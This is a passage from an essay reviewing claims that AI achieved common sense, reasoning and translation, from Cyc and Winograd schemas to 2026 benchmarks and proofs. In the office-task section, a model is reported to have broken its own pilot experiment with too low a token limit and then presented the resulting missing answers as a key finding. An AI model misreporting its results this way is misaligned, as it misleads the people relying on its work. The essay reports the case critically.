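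Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among Cyc's customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that doctors at the Cleveland Clinic could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" to look for candidates for a clinical study. This search tool was useful, but it required adding new medical knowledge to Cyc, as with any specialised database.

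Lenat deserves some credit for calibration. He originally gave himself only a 10 to 20 percent chance of success and expected the work to take twenty years, according to a magazine profile excerpted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*. A 15 percent forecast for something that doesn't happen has an excellent Brier score of about 0.02. His later forecasts, made ten years into the project when he had a company to run, were much more optimistic.

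### Did robots solve symbol grounding?

Critics had a more basic complaint, that projects like Cyc connected symbols only to other symbols. Cyc's entry for "cup", for example, leads to entries such as "container" and "drink", but not to an actual cup. In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared this to trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The symbol grounding problem is how a machine's symbols could have meaning for the machine itself, and not only for the people who read them.

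*The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (Steels, 2008) makes about as direct a claim as the field has produced. Luc Steels limited the claim to words that can refer to things a robot can perceive, which leaves out words like "serendipity". He also pointed out that robots had, in one sense, managed grounding by the early 1970s, when a robot called Shakey could obey a command to go into the next room and approach the big pyramid. But Shakey's designers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" meant and programmed those meanings in. Steels thought teaching robots words from labelled examples would never solve the problem either, because people still chose the examples and supplied the words.

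So Steels had robots make up their own words. In his colour guessing game, two robots stand at a table with coloured samples on it. One privately picks a sample, finds a colour category that sets it apart from the others, and says its name for that category. The other looks up the name in its own vocabulary and points to the sample that matches. Both then learn whether the guess was right, and over many games their words and categories come to match. Steels offered the robots' growing success in these games as the objective test of his claim.

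This is good evidence that machines can invent colour words and agree on what they refer to, but naming colours is a small part of language. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi replied that the step most in need of research was moving from words that point at things to words that get their meaning from other words. For example, someone who knows what horses and stripes are can learn what a zebra is without seeing one. Cangelosi's article invited comments from other experts, so many of them evidently still considered the question open.

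Today's models can name the colours in a photograph, though they learned the word "red" from human writing and human-labelled pictures, the route Steels rejected. By his standard, the meanings they use still come from people. This has limited what machines can do much less than he expected, though it may matter to philosophers.

### The trophy and the suitcase

Lenat's 1995 article contains an example that later became a famous test. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. Replace "feared" with "advocated" and it means the demonstrators. Lenat wrote that statistics and word frequencies do not resolve such questions. He had adapted the sentence from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis, and in 2010 Hector Levesque proposed a whole test of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge. This is the first pair on his list:

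- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. Only one word differs, so a crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one sentence right and the other wrong. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, and guessing scores 50%. Levesque also excluded pairs in which the changed word is commonly associated with one of the answers. This rules out using a racecar and a school bus with "fast" and "slow", because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

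Kocijan, Davis and colleagues describe what happened next in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). Six systems entered the only contest, held in 2016, and the best scored 58% on 60 similar pronoun problems taken mostly from existing texts. In May 2019, a language model that Vid Kocijan and others had trained further on pronoun problems reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences. By November another team had reached 90.1%. People scored 92% on about half of the same set.

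Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had helped create the challenge, and Davis wrote most of the sentences. They nevertheless conclude that passing it did not show common sense. They had meant the sentences to require common sense, but other researchers found that 37 of the 273 could be solved from simple word associations. A model trained on pronoun problems may also apply the fact that large things don't fit into small ones only when it is resolving pronouns. The sentences leave large parts of common sense untested, with almost nothing about what one person believes another person knows. And models that chose the right answer often couldn't pick out the right explanation for it.

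The word associations can't account for much of the result. Even if the system that scored 90.1% got all 37 of the easy sentences right, it still scored about 89% on the rest. The argument about special training is stronger, but it doesn't apply to GPT-3, a general language model that scored 88.3% in 2020 without training on pronoun problems. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the critique they cite covers only systems with special training. However, GPT-3 may have seen the sentences before, since they had been online for years. It also failed on other simple questions about everyday situations, so their conclusion was right for the models of 2022.

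The test's designers assumed that a machine would need knowledge about fitting and size to work out what "it" means, because people seem to use that knowledge. Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence and ignore the problem of understanding.

WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 such problems published in 2020, was meant to be harder to beat. Crowd workers wrote the problems, and an algorithm then removed those that simple classifiers could solve from statistical patterns. The first score was 79.1%, and about a year later a system reached 91.3%, compared with 94% for people. Kocijan and colleagues found that many of the problems left after this filtering were poor. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar and Robert with anxiety, and the question is who had terrible nerves. A system can answer correctly just by associating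 "anxiety" with "nerves".

### Easy questions in November 2026

Much better evidence is now available. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The team kept a question only if at least one of several leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and most of the 18 tested models came out later. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The team dropped a family if fewer than three out of four people had solved its original question.

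The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counts a family of four questions as passed only if the model answers each one correctly four times out of four. The top five passed 86% of families on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92%.

Whether 86% is a bad score depends on the comparison. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The leading models do much better because most of their errors are on the same few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, and gave at least one right answer in four tries on 97.9% of the questions. Retrying therefore almost never helped, and about 11 of the 544 questions account for nearly all its errors.

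Visual perception accounts for 73% of all the wrong answers, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Longer reasoning hardly helps with these. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score on the strict measure rose from 55% to 98% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% for vision. A model that counts five mugs when there are four has made a visual error, and it may still get questions about what mugs are for right. About 8% of the wrong answers look more like failures of common sense. In these, the model accepted a false premise, or gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle although someone had changed the key detail. People accept false premises too. Three out of four human testers named a real treaty when a question was about an event that never happened.

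The human testers, working alone and without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right. This makes it difficult to argue that the best models lack something that every adult has. It doesn't prove that the models have more common sense than people, because the team selected questions that models had failed and people had mostly solved, which tends to lower the models' scores and raise people's. Also, nobody measured how consistent people are over 16 answers.

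The exam has a more serious limitation as evidence about common sense, since only 16 of its 544 questions fall under commonsense and physical reasoning. In the wider group of reasoning and language tasks, the three best models passed 16 of the 18 task families (89%). With so few families, that score is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 100%.

A written answer also doesn't show that a robot could act on the same knowledge. Kocijan and colleagues point out that a fact such as "what doesn't fit in a box won't fit in a smaller one" is the same whether someone uses it to read a sentence or to load a van. A person can use it for both, but a model can write that milk spills from a tipped bottle while a robot running on that model still tips the bottle, because it misjudged the angle or didn't connect the sentence with its own movement. Yann LeCun's example of an object on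 a table, which moves when someone pushes the table, is about this kind of knowledge. In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues judged that robots' understanding of the world around them was extremely limited. That judgement is now old, but high scores on *Humanity's First Exam* can't overturn it, because the models only had to answer questions.

### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that reason in logic can have common sense (McCarthy, 1959) | Overtaken | Models now draw everyday conclusions, after learning from text |
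| The frame problem is solved (Reiter, 1991; Shanahan, 1997) | Held narrowly | True of the logical problem, not of finding what is relevant |
| With a million facts entered by hand, a machine can learn the rest by reading (Lenat) | Overtaken | Cyc never did, but language models learn by reading without those facts |
| Statistics can't settle what "they" refers to (Lenat) | Failed | Models trained to predict text do it about as well as people |
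| Symbol grounding is solved (Steels) | Held narrowly | True of colour words in a robot game |
| Machines match people on Winograd schemas (2019) | Held narrowly | True of the test, but the models of the time lacked common sense |
| A machine that passes the Winograd test has common sense (Levesque) | Failed | Its own designers concluded this |

The claim that machines now have common sense is close to true for written questions. The best models rarely fail on ordinary questions, even ones that researchers picked because earlier models had failed on them, and they are improving quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92% of the families on the strict measure, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, passed only 54%. The claim is a little further from true for pictures, and it is still an open question for robots.

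A network that started with no facts could acquire common sense by learning to predict the next word, a method none of the early claimants proposed. McCarthy and Lenat both expected people to write the knowledge down in logic first. Lenat was right that a machine could learn most of its common sense by reading, but he thought it would need a million facts before it could start.

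## Did machines learn to reason?

Reasoning is the step-by-step combination of known things into a conclusion that nobody could look up. To break an alibi, for example, a detective has to combine a train ticket and a witness's statement with the common-sense fact that nobody can be in two cities at once. AI researchers have announced twice that machines could reason, in 1956 about a program that found proofs in logic and in 2024 about a language model that worked through problems before answering.

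### A program that found proofs

In January 1956 Herbert Simon told his students that he and Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. This was the Logic Theorist, a program they designed with Cliff Shaw, which first ran on a computer later that year. It was designed to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the book in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from a few logical axioms.

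The program worked backwards from the theorem. It first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would turn into the target if it replaced some of the symbols. Here is the theorem that a statement which implies its own falsehood is false:

$$(p \to \neg p) \to \neg p$$

One axiom is $(p \lor p) \to p$, where $\lor$ means "or". Replacing $p$ with $\neg p$ ("not $p$") gives $(\neg p \lor \neg p) \to \neg p$. The book defines $a \to b$ as $\neg a \lor b$, so $\neg p \lor \neg p$ can be written as $p \to \neg p$. The result is $(p \to \neg p) \to \neg p$, which completes the proof.

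When no substitution worked, the program looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies the target" and tried to prove A instead. To prove "A implies C", it could also take a known theorem that A implies B and try to prove that B implies C.

Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the Logic Theorist 52 theorems from the second chapter of Principia Mathematica, and it proved 38. It ran out of time or memory on most of the others. One of its proofs was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's. Simon wrote in his memoirs that the program had "solved the venerable mind/body problem" by explaining how a system made of matter can have the properties of mind.

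Proving 38 theorems was too little evidence for such a large claim. In 1960 the logician Hao Wang reported a program that proved more than 200 of the book's theorems, including all 38, in under three minutes. Wang used a routine that is guaranteed to settle any statement in this part of logic, so proving the theorems did not require anything like human thought.

### Why search failed on larger problems

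In 1958 Simon and Newell wrote that there were now "machines that think, that learn and that create". They expected that in the "visible future" these machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, and they added some predictions with deadlines. By then they were working on a more ambitious program, the General Problem Solver.

The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. One problem it worked on was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The most important difference at the start is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. The program couldn't move that disc while others lay on top of it, so it made clearing them away a new goal and applied the same method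 to that.

George Ernst and Newell's 1969 book on the program covered eleven kinds of problem. But for each kind, a person had to write down the possible actions and which differences each one reduced, so people had done much of the reasoning before the program started.

The more basic trouble was that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the solution. If a program can choose among $b$ actions at each step and the solution takes $d$ steps, there are $b^d$ sequences to search. With ten actions and five steps, there are 100,000 sequences. A computer checking a million per second would finish in a tenth of a second, but with 20 steps it would need about three million years.

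Newell and Simon knew this, and used rules of thumb to discard unpromising actions. Suppose such a rule discards seven out of ten. The 20-step problem then has $3^{20}$ sequences, about 3.5 billion, and takes 58 minutes. With the same rule, a 40-step problem takes 385,000 years. Better rules made particular problems feasible, but somewhat longer ones remained out of reach. In a 1973 report for the British government, James Lighthill blamed this "combinatorial explosion" for many of AI's disappointments, and funding in Britain fell.

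An experienced mathematician considers only a few of the possible next steps, and usually can't say how she chose them. Nobody could write that skill down as rules, but language models later learned something like it from examples.

### Letting a language model work on paper

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. If it has to answer a problem immediately, all the work must fit into that amount. Writing out intermediate steps adds computation and lets the model read back its earlier results instead of holding everything internally.

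Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) exploited this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight examples with the steps written out before each question. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, this raised the score of Google's largest model from 18% to 57% without further training. They explicitly left open whether the network was "actually reasoning".

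The next step was to train models to use such steps well, through reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a model according to the rewards its outputs earn. The model attempts each problem several times, and a simple program checks the final answers. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek published, attempt $i$ gets the reward $r_i = 1$ if its answer is right and 0 otherwise, and the training program calculates

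$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward over the attempts and $s$ their standard deviation. Suppose two attempts out of eight are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so $A$ is about $+1.7$ for the right attempts and $-0.6$ for the wrong ones. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every $A$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

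Nobody has to grade the individual steps. The model reaches the right answer more often when it happens to check its work or abandon a bad approach, so training makes these habits more common. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this training alone raised a model's score on AIME, an American math competition for strong school students, from 15.6% to 71%.

OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning for o1, which it announced in September 2024 as a model trained "to perform complex reasoning". On the AIME problems, o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. It also beat experts with doctorates on difficult science questions, though OpenAI added that this did not make it more capable than such people in every respect. OpenAI was using benchmark claims to support an ability claim, that models can reason.

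### Kiwis, and variables with new names

A month later Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) published *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 of the GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A model that reasons should do equally well on every version, while one that remembers the published problems should do worse on the new ones. Most models did somewhat worse, but the difference was small for the best ones. An early version of o1 scored 94.9% on the original test and 92.7% on the new versions.

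The paper also stressed that scores varied from one set of 100 problems to the next, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model is right 93% of the time, chance alone would make its score vary by about 2.6 points between such sets, and o1's score varied by about two.

Scores fell much further in a second test, in which the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. The drop was 17.5 points for an early version of o1, 32 for GPT-4o and more than 65 for the weakest model. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models can't reason logically and instead reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

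An OpenAI researcher replied that better instructions would probably fix these failures. More importantly, nobody gave the altered problems to people, and schoolchildren also tend to use every number in a word problem. The o1 model's accuracy fell about half as much as GPT-4o's, which suggests that the new training reduced the weakness and that it isn't a permanent feature of language models.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, made a similar objection in January 2025, in reply to Altman's claim to know how to build AGI. He cited a study in which o1 did about 30% worse on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, after minor changes such as new variable names. Renaming a variable doesn't change the mathematics, so some of o1's success must have come from having seen the problems before.

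New problems are a better test of that question than altered old ones. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, on problems written for the event. By November 2026, models had also nearly stopped failing on close variants of old problems, at least in mathematics, judging by Gemini 4 Carbon's near-perfect score on the strict measure in *Humanity's First Exam*.

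### The Tower of Hanoi again

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on four puzzles that could be made harder in small steps, including the Tower of Hanoi. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles neared that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution procedure hardly helped.

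Many readers took this as proof that the models were not reasoning. Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the AI model Claude as an author. He objected that the models had to print every move. A tower of 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, and at about ten tokens (pieces of words) per move that is several times the limit of 64,000 tokens. He also noted that the models had received a zero for not solving some river-crossing puzzles that were impossible, because six pairs of travellers cannot cross under the rules in a boat for three. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one.

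Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles and the largest towers, but neither point explains the collapse in accuracy. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which is well within the models' token limit, yet their accuracy was already close to zero at that size. In the river-crossing puzzle, they were failing with three pairs, which is a solvable case. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so writing it takes little reasoning. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

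A simpler explanation covers much of the Hanoi result. A solution counts only if every move is right. If a model gets each move right with probability $a$, independently of the others, its chance of solving the whole tower is

$$P = a^{\,2^n - 1}$$

With $a = 0.99$, that is 28% for seven discs, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. Accuracy would seem to collapse even though the model is as good at each move as before. Compounding errors would also explain why the solution procedure didn't help, since the models were failing to carry it out. They do not explain why the models wrote less on the harder puzzles, which looks more like giving up.

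In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) confirmed that errors in carrying out the moves could be overcome. They gave a language model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time, and had several copies vote on each move. The system completed a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Apple's experiment therefore exposed a real weakness of 2025 models in long, exact work without tools, but it was poor evidence that they could not reason at all.

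### Tests designed to show what was missing

In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, published a set of puzzles called ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers helps little.

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop launched a prize for solving the ARC test. Knoop's announcement called a solution "on the critical path towards AGI" and said it would at least make possible a new kind of programming in which programs generalise perfectly and reliably. That December OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet wrote that passing the test did not amount to AGI. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but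 hard for AI. A few weeks later he described the test as "the simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible".

He had always stressed that the puzzles were easy for people. But he also argued in his 2019 paper that the test allowed fair comparisons of general intelligence between machines and humans, so a pass came to mean much less once a machine was close to achieving it.

His organisation, ARC Prize, then released two harder tests. In ARC-AGI-2, the rules are more complicated. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public, with no training, solved each of its puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, added a top level, Tier 4, to its FrontierMath benchmark of unpublished problems, meant to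 be as hard as research. Machines overcame all three within a year and a half:

| Test | Early score | Late score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted (November 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a revised version (September 2026) |

The late ARC scores are from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% and 100%, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's lower figure for the standard setup. The FrontierMath score is from the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported it as 97.6%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98%. Epoch revised the problems between the two FrontierMath scores, so they are not strictly comparable, but no revision could account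 for most of the difference.

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from setups that differ in what the model may remember. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the model's reasoning disappears after every action. OpenAI objected that no commercial product works this way. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports the results of keeping the reasoning and summarising older material. ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups.

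The memory matters more than the amount of reasoning. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup, depending on the effort setting. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with no extra reasoning. The adapted setup seems the fairer comparison with people, since a person playing these games doesn't lose her train of thought after each move. ARC Prize also has a reasonable case for the standard setup, since it expects a future AGI to manage with only its own notes.

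The test's makers were also wrong to expect, before the launch, that AI would need many more actions than people to work out a game, even if it won in the end. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize called this a "step-function change" but repeated that it was not claiming the model was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

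Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepted that the advance looked genuine. The model's notes on the games looked like small symbolic models of each world, and he had argued for years that AI needs such models. He said the key question was how robust that ability is, and suspected the model would do best in fields where answers can be verified.

### From 38 theorems to the Riemann hypothesis

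Mathematics is the clearest of those fields, and by 2026 machines were proving results that nobody had been able to prove before. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among $n$ points in a plane grows only barely faster than $n$. The model found arrangements with substantially more such pairs, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported at the time.

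In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and the company's model Claude had found. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on a single line. If so, the count of primes up to any number stays very close to its expected value. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

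The code is in Lean, a language for proofs in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step against the rules of logic. Readers don't have to follow the argument to know that it is valid, but they do have to check that the code proves the right statement and doesn't exploit a bug. Within a day, the Lean community had compared the theorem with an existing formal statement of the hypothesis and run the proof through several independently written checkers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that others have since rewritten the proof in roughly 76,000 lines.

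On the day Alpöge announced the proof, a colleague of the mathematician Alessandro Masullo posted Masullo's own 940-page attempt, written without AI. Torres recounts that within about eight hours readers had reported problems they found in it with the help of AI models.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes a joint effort in which Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A report in Quanta Magazine, which Torres summarises, contrasts this proof with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that the classes VP and VNP differ. This problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been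 open since 1979.

These proofs would be hard to explain as remembered steps in a slightly new order. Mirzadeh and colleagues could explain answers to primary-school problems that way because the training data contained thousands of similar problems. It didn't contain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Models may well assemble such proofs from familiar techniques, but mathematicians mostly do the same.

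### Eleven office tasks

In October, Epoch's staff also gave six models 11 tasks from the staff's own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without human help.

The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts this as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In November Epoch repeated the test with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, then the two leading models on its general index of AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard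 for staff.

Some of the failures were matters of taste, such as a cluttered chart, but another was plainly a failure of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, which had recently scored 97.6% on research-level mathematics, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A competent researcher would first have checked whether the setup was at fault.

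The test was strict, however, because work passes only if it meets every criterion. A model that meets most criteria can still fail nearly every time. If a task had 20 independent criteria, a model would need about a 97% chance of meeting each one to pass half the time. Unlike new employees, the models also got no comments on their drafts. The 11 tasks, all from one small institute, are a narrow sample of office work.

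A larger test shows the same gap and how fast it is closing. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system completed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, completed 15.8%. Epoch has already dropped one task, making basic charts, from its own test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

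Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that call for judgement. Training probably explains part of this. A program can check whether the answer to a competition problem is 204, but not whether an experiment is informative, so reinforcement learning gets much less feedback on tasks that call for judgement. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

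### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machines think, and will soon handle every kind of problem people do (Simon and Newell, 1958) | Overtaken | Hand-written search rules failed on larger problems; trained models got much further |
| o1 can perform complex reasoning (OpenAI, 2024) | Held narrowly | True of competition problems, but an irrelevant clause cost it 17.5 points |
| Language models only imitate reasoning steps (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) | Failed in mathematics | Later models proved theorems that nobody had proved |
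| Solving ARC lies on the path to AGI (Knoop, 2024) | Open | Models solve it, but nobody can say yet whether AGI required it |
| Machines can reason in mathematics | Held | They solve new problems, and a proof checker confirms many of the results |
| Machines can reason about any subject | Held narrowly | True where a task and its answer are well defined, much less so elsewhere |

The conclusion about mathematics is about as secure as any in AI, because it doesn't depend on a benchmark that could have leaked into training data or on anyone's opinion of what "real" reasoning is. It also doesn't depend on models getting better at anything else.

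The verdict on general reasoning is less certain, and could change soon. Models do reason outside mathematics, in programming for example, and ARC-AGI-3 shows they can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. But a claim that systems have an ability is false if they regularly fail on an ordinary kind of case, and noticing that one's own experiment is broken is an ordinary part of research. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who studies how people use AI at work, tested the claim for intellectual tasks on a computer and concluded that it was "almost" true.

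## Were translation, speech recognition, driving and protein structure solved when researchers said so?

Nobody can list every subject a person might reason about, so claims about general reasoning are hard to score. Translating, transcribing speech, driving and predicting the shapes of proteins are narrower tasks, and success is easier to measure. Between 1954 and 2020, researchers or executives announced that each of these tasks was solved or soon would be.

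### Six rules and 250 words

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a translation program they had built together. At IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences, and a computer printed English ones such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The demonstration made the front page of the New York Times. The program was small, with 250 word stems and endings, six rules and little more than 60 sentences (Hutchins 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*).

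Each dictionary entry had code numbers, and the computer followed rules about which codes to look for in neighbouring entries. The stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle". Its code made the computer check the next ending and choose "angle" for *-a* or "coal" for *-ya*. Another rule swapped two words, so that *gyeneral mayor* came out as "major general".

Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that machine translation "in important functional areas of several languages" might well be achieved in five years, perhaps three. According to Chemical & Engineering News (1954), he estimated that translating scientific and technical literature might take as many as a hundred rules.

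The sample avoided most of what makes translation difficult. It contained no questions, negations or subordinate clauses, and the dictionary gave each Russian word at most two English equivalents. That also limited the combinatorial explosion, since a ten-word sentence then has at most 1,024 combinations of meanings, compared with nearly ten million with five equivalents per word. Hutchins also found that the makers had designed dictionary entries specifically for the 20 or so sentences on general topics, the ones that had most impressed the journalists. When Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

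Ten years of disappointing results led the project's American funders to set up a committee, ALPAC. It reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation, and that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. Funding in the United States collapsed. One of the committee's main arguments was that people had to edit the output heavily. It pointed out that the 1954 output had needed no editing, while the output of later Georgetown systems did. Hutchins calls this comparison a mistake, because the 1954 program only had to translate sentences its makers had prepared it for. The demonstration had made sponsors too hopeful, and it later made systems that had to translate unfamiliar sentences look like a step backwards.

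In 1997, the website Babel Fish began offering the public rough translations of ordinary text, 38 years after the later of Dostert's two dates.

### Parity with human translators, one sentence at a time

In March 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its system for translating Chinese news into English had reached human parity. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores that people give to machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time, from 0 to 100, for how accurately they conveyed the Chinese. The system averaged 69.0 and the professional translators 68.5.

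Under this definition, a small or insensitive test makes parity easier to reach. But Microsoft's test was fairly sensitive, since it could distinguish a score of 69.0 from 67.3, the score raters gave to Google translations corrected by people. Hassan and colleagues also warned that the result might not apply to other languages or kinds of text.

The trouble was in what the raters saw. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, took the same translations and asked professional translators to choose the better of each pair. Sometimes they showed a single sentence and sometimes a whole article. Ties make up the rest of each row:

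| What raters judged | Preferred the machine | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 50% |

The machine's lead in accuracy on single sentences was not statistically significant, but its deficit on whole articles was. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, and in one article it gave an app three different names, including "WeChat Move" and "Twitter Move Car". A rater who sees only one of these sentences has little reason to object to the name.

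Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found another problem, which was that half of the 2,001 test sentences had originally been written in English. The organisers of a translation contest had translated them into Chinese, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and the vocabulary of the original Chinese was 13% more varied. On a scale calculated from raters' rankings, the human translations of originally Chinese text scored 1.94 and the machine's scored 1.20. For text originally in English, the machine scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine than bilingual researchers with no training in translation. Only five people rated the translations, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

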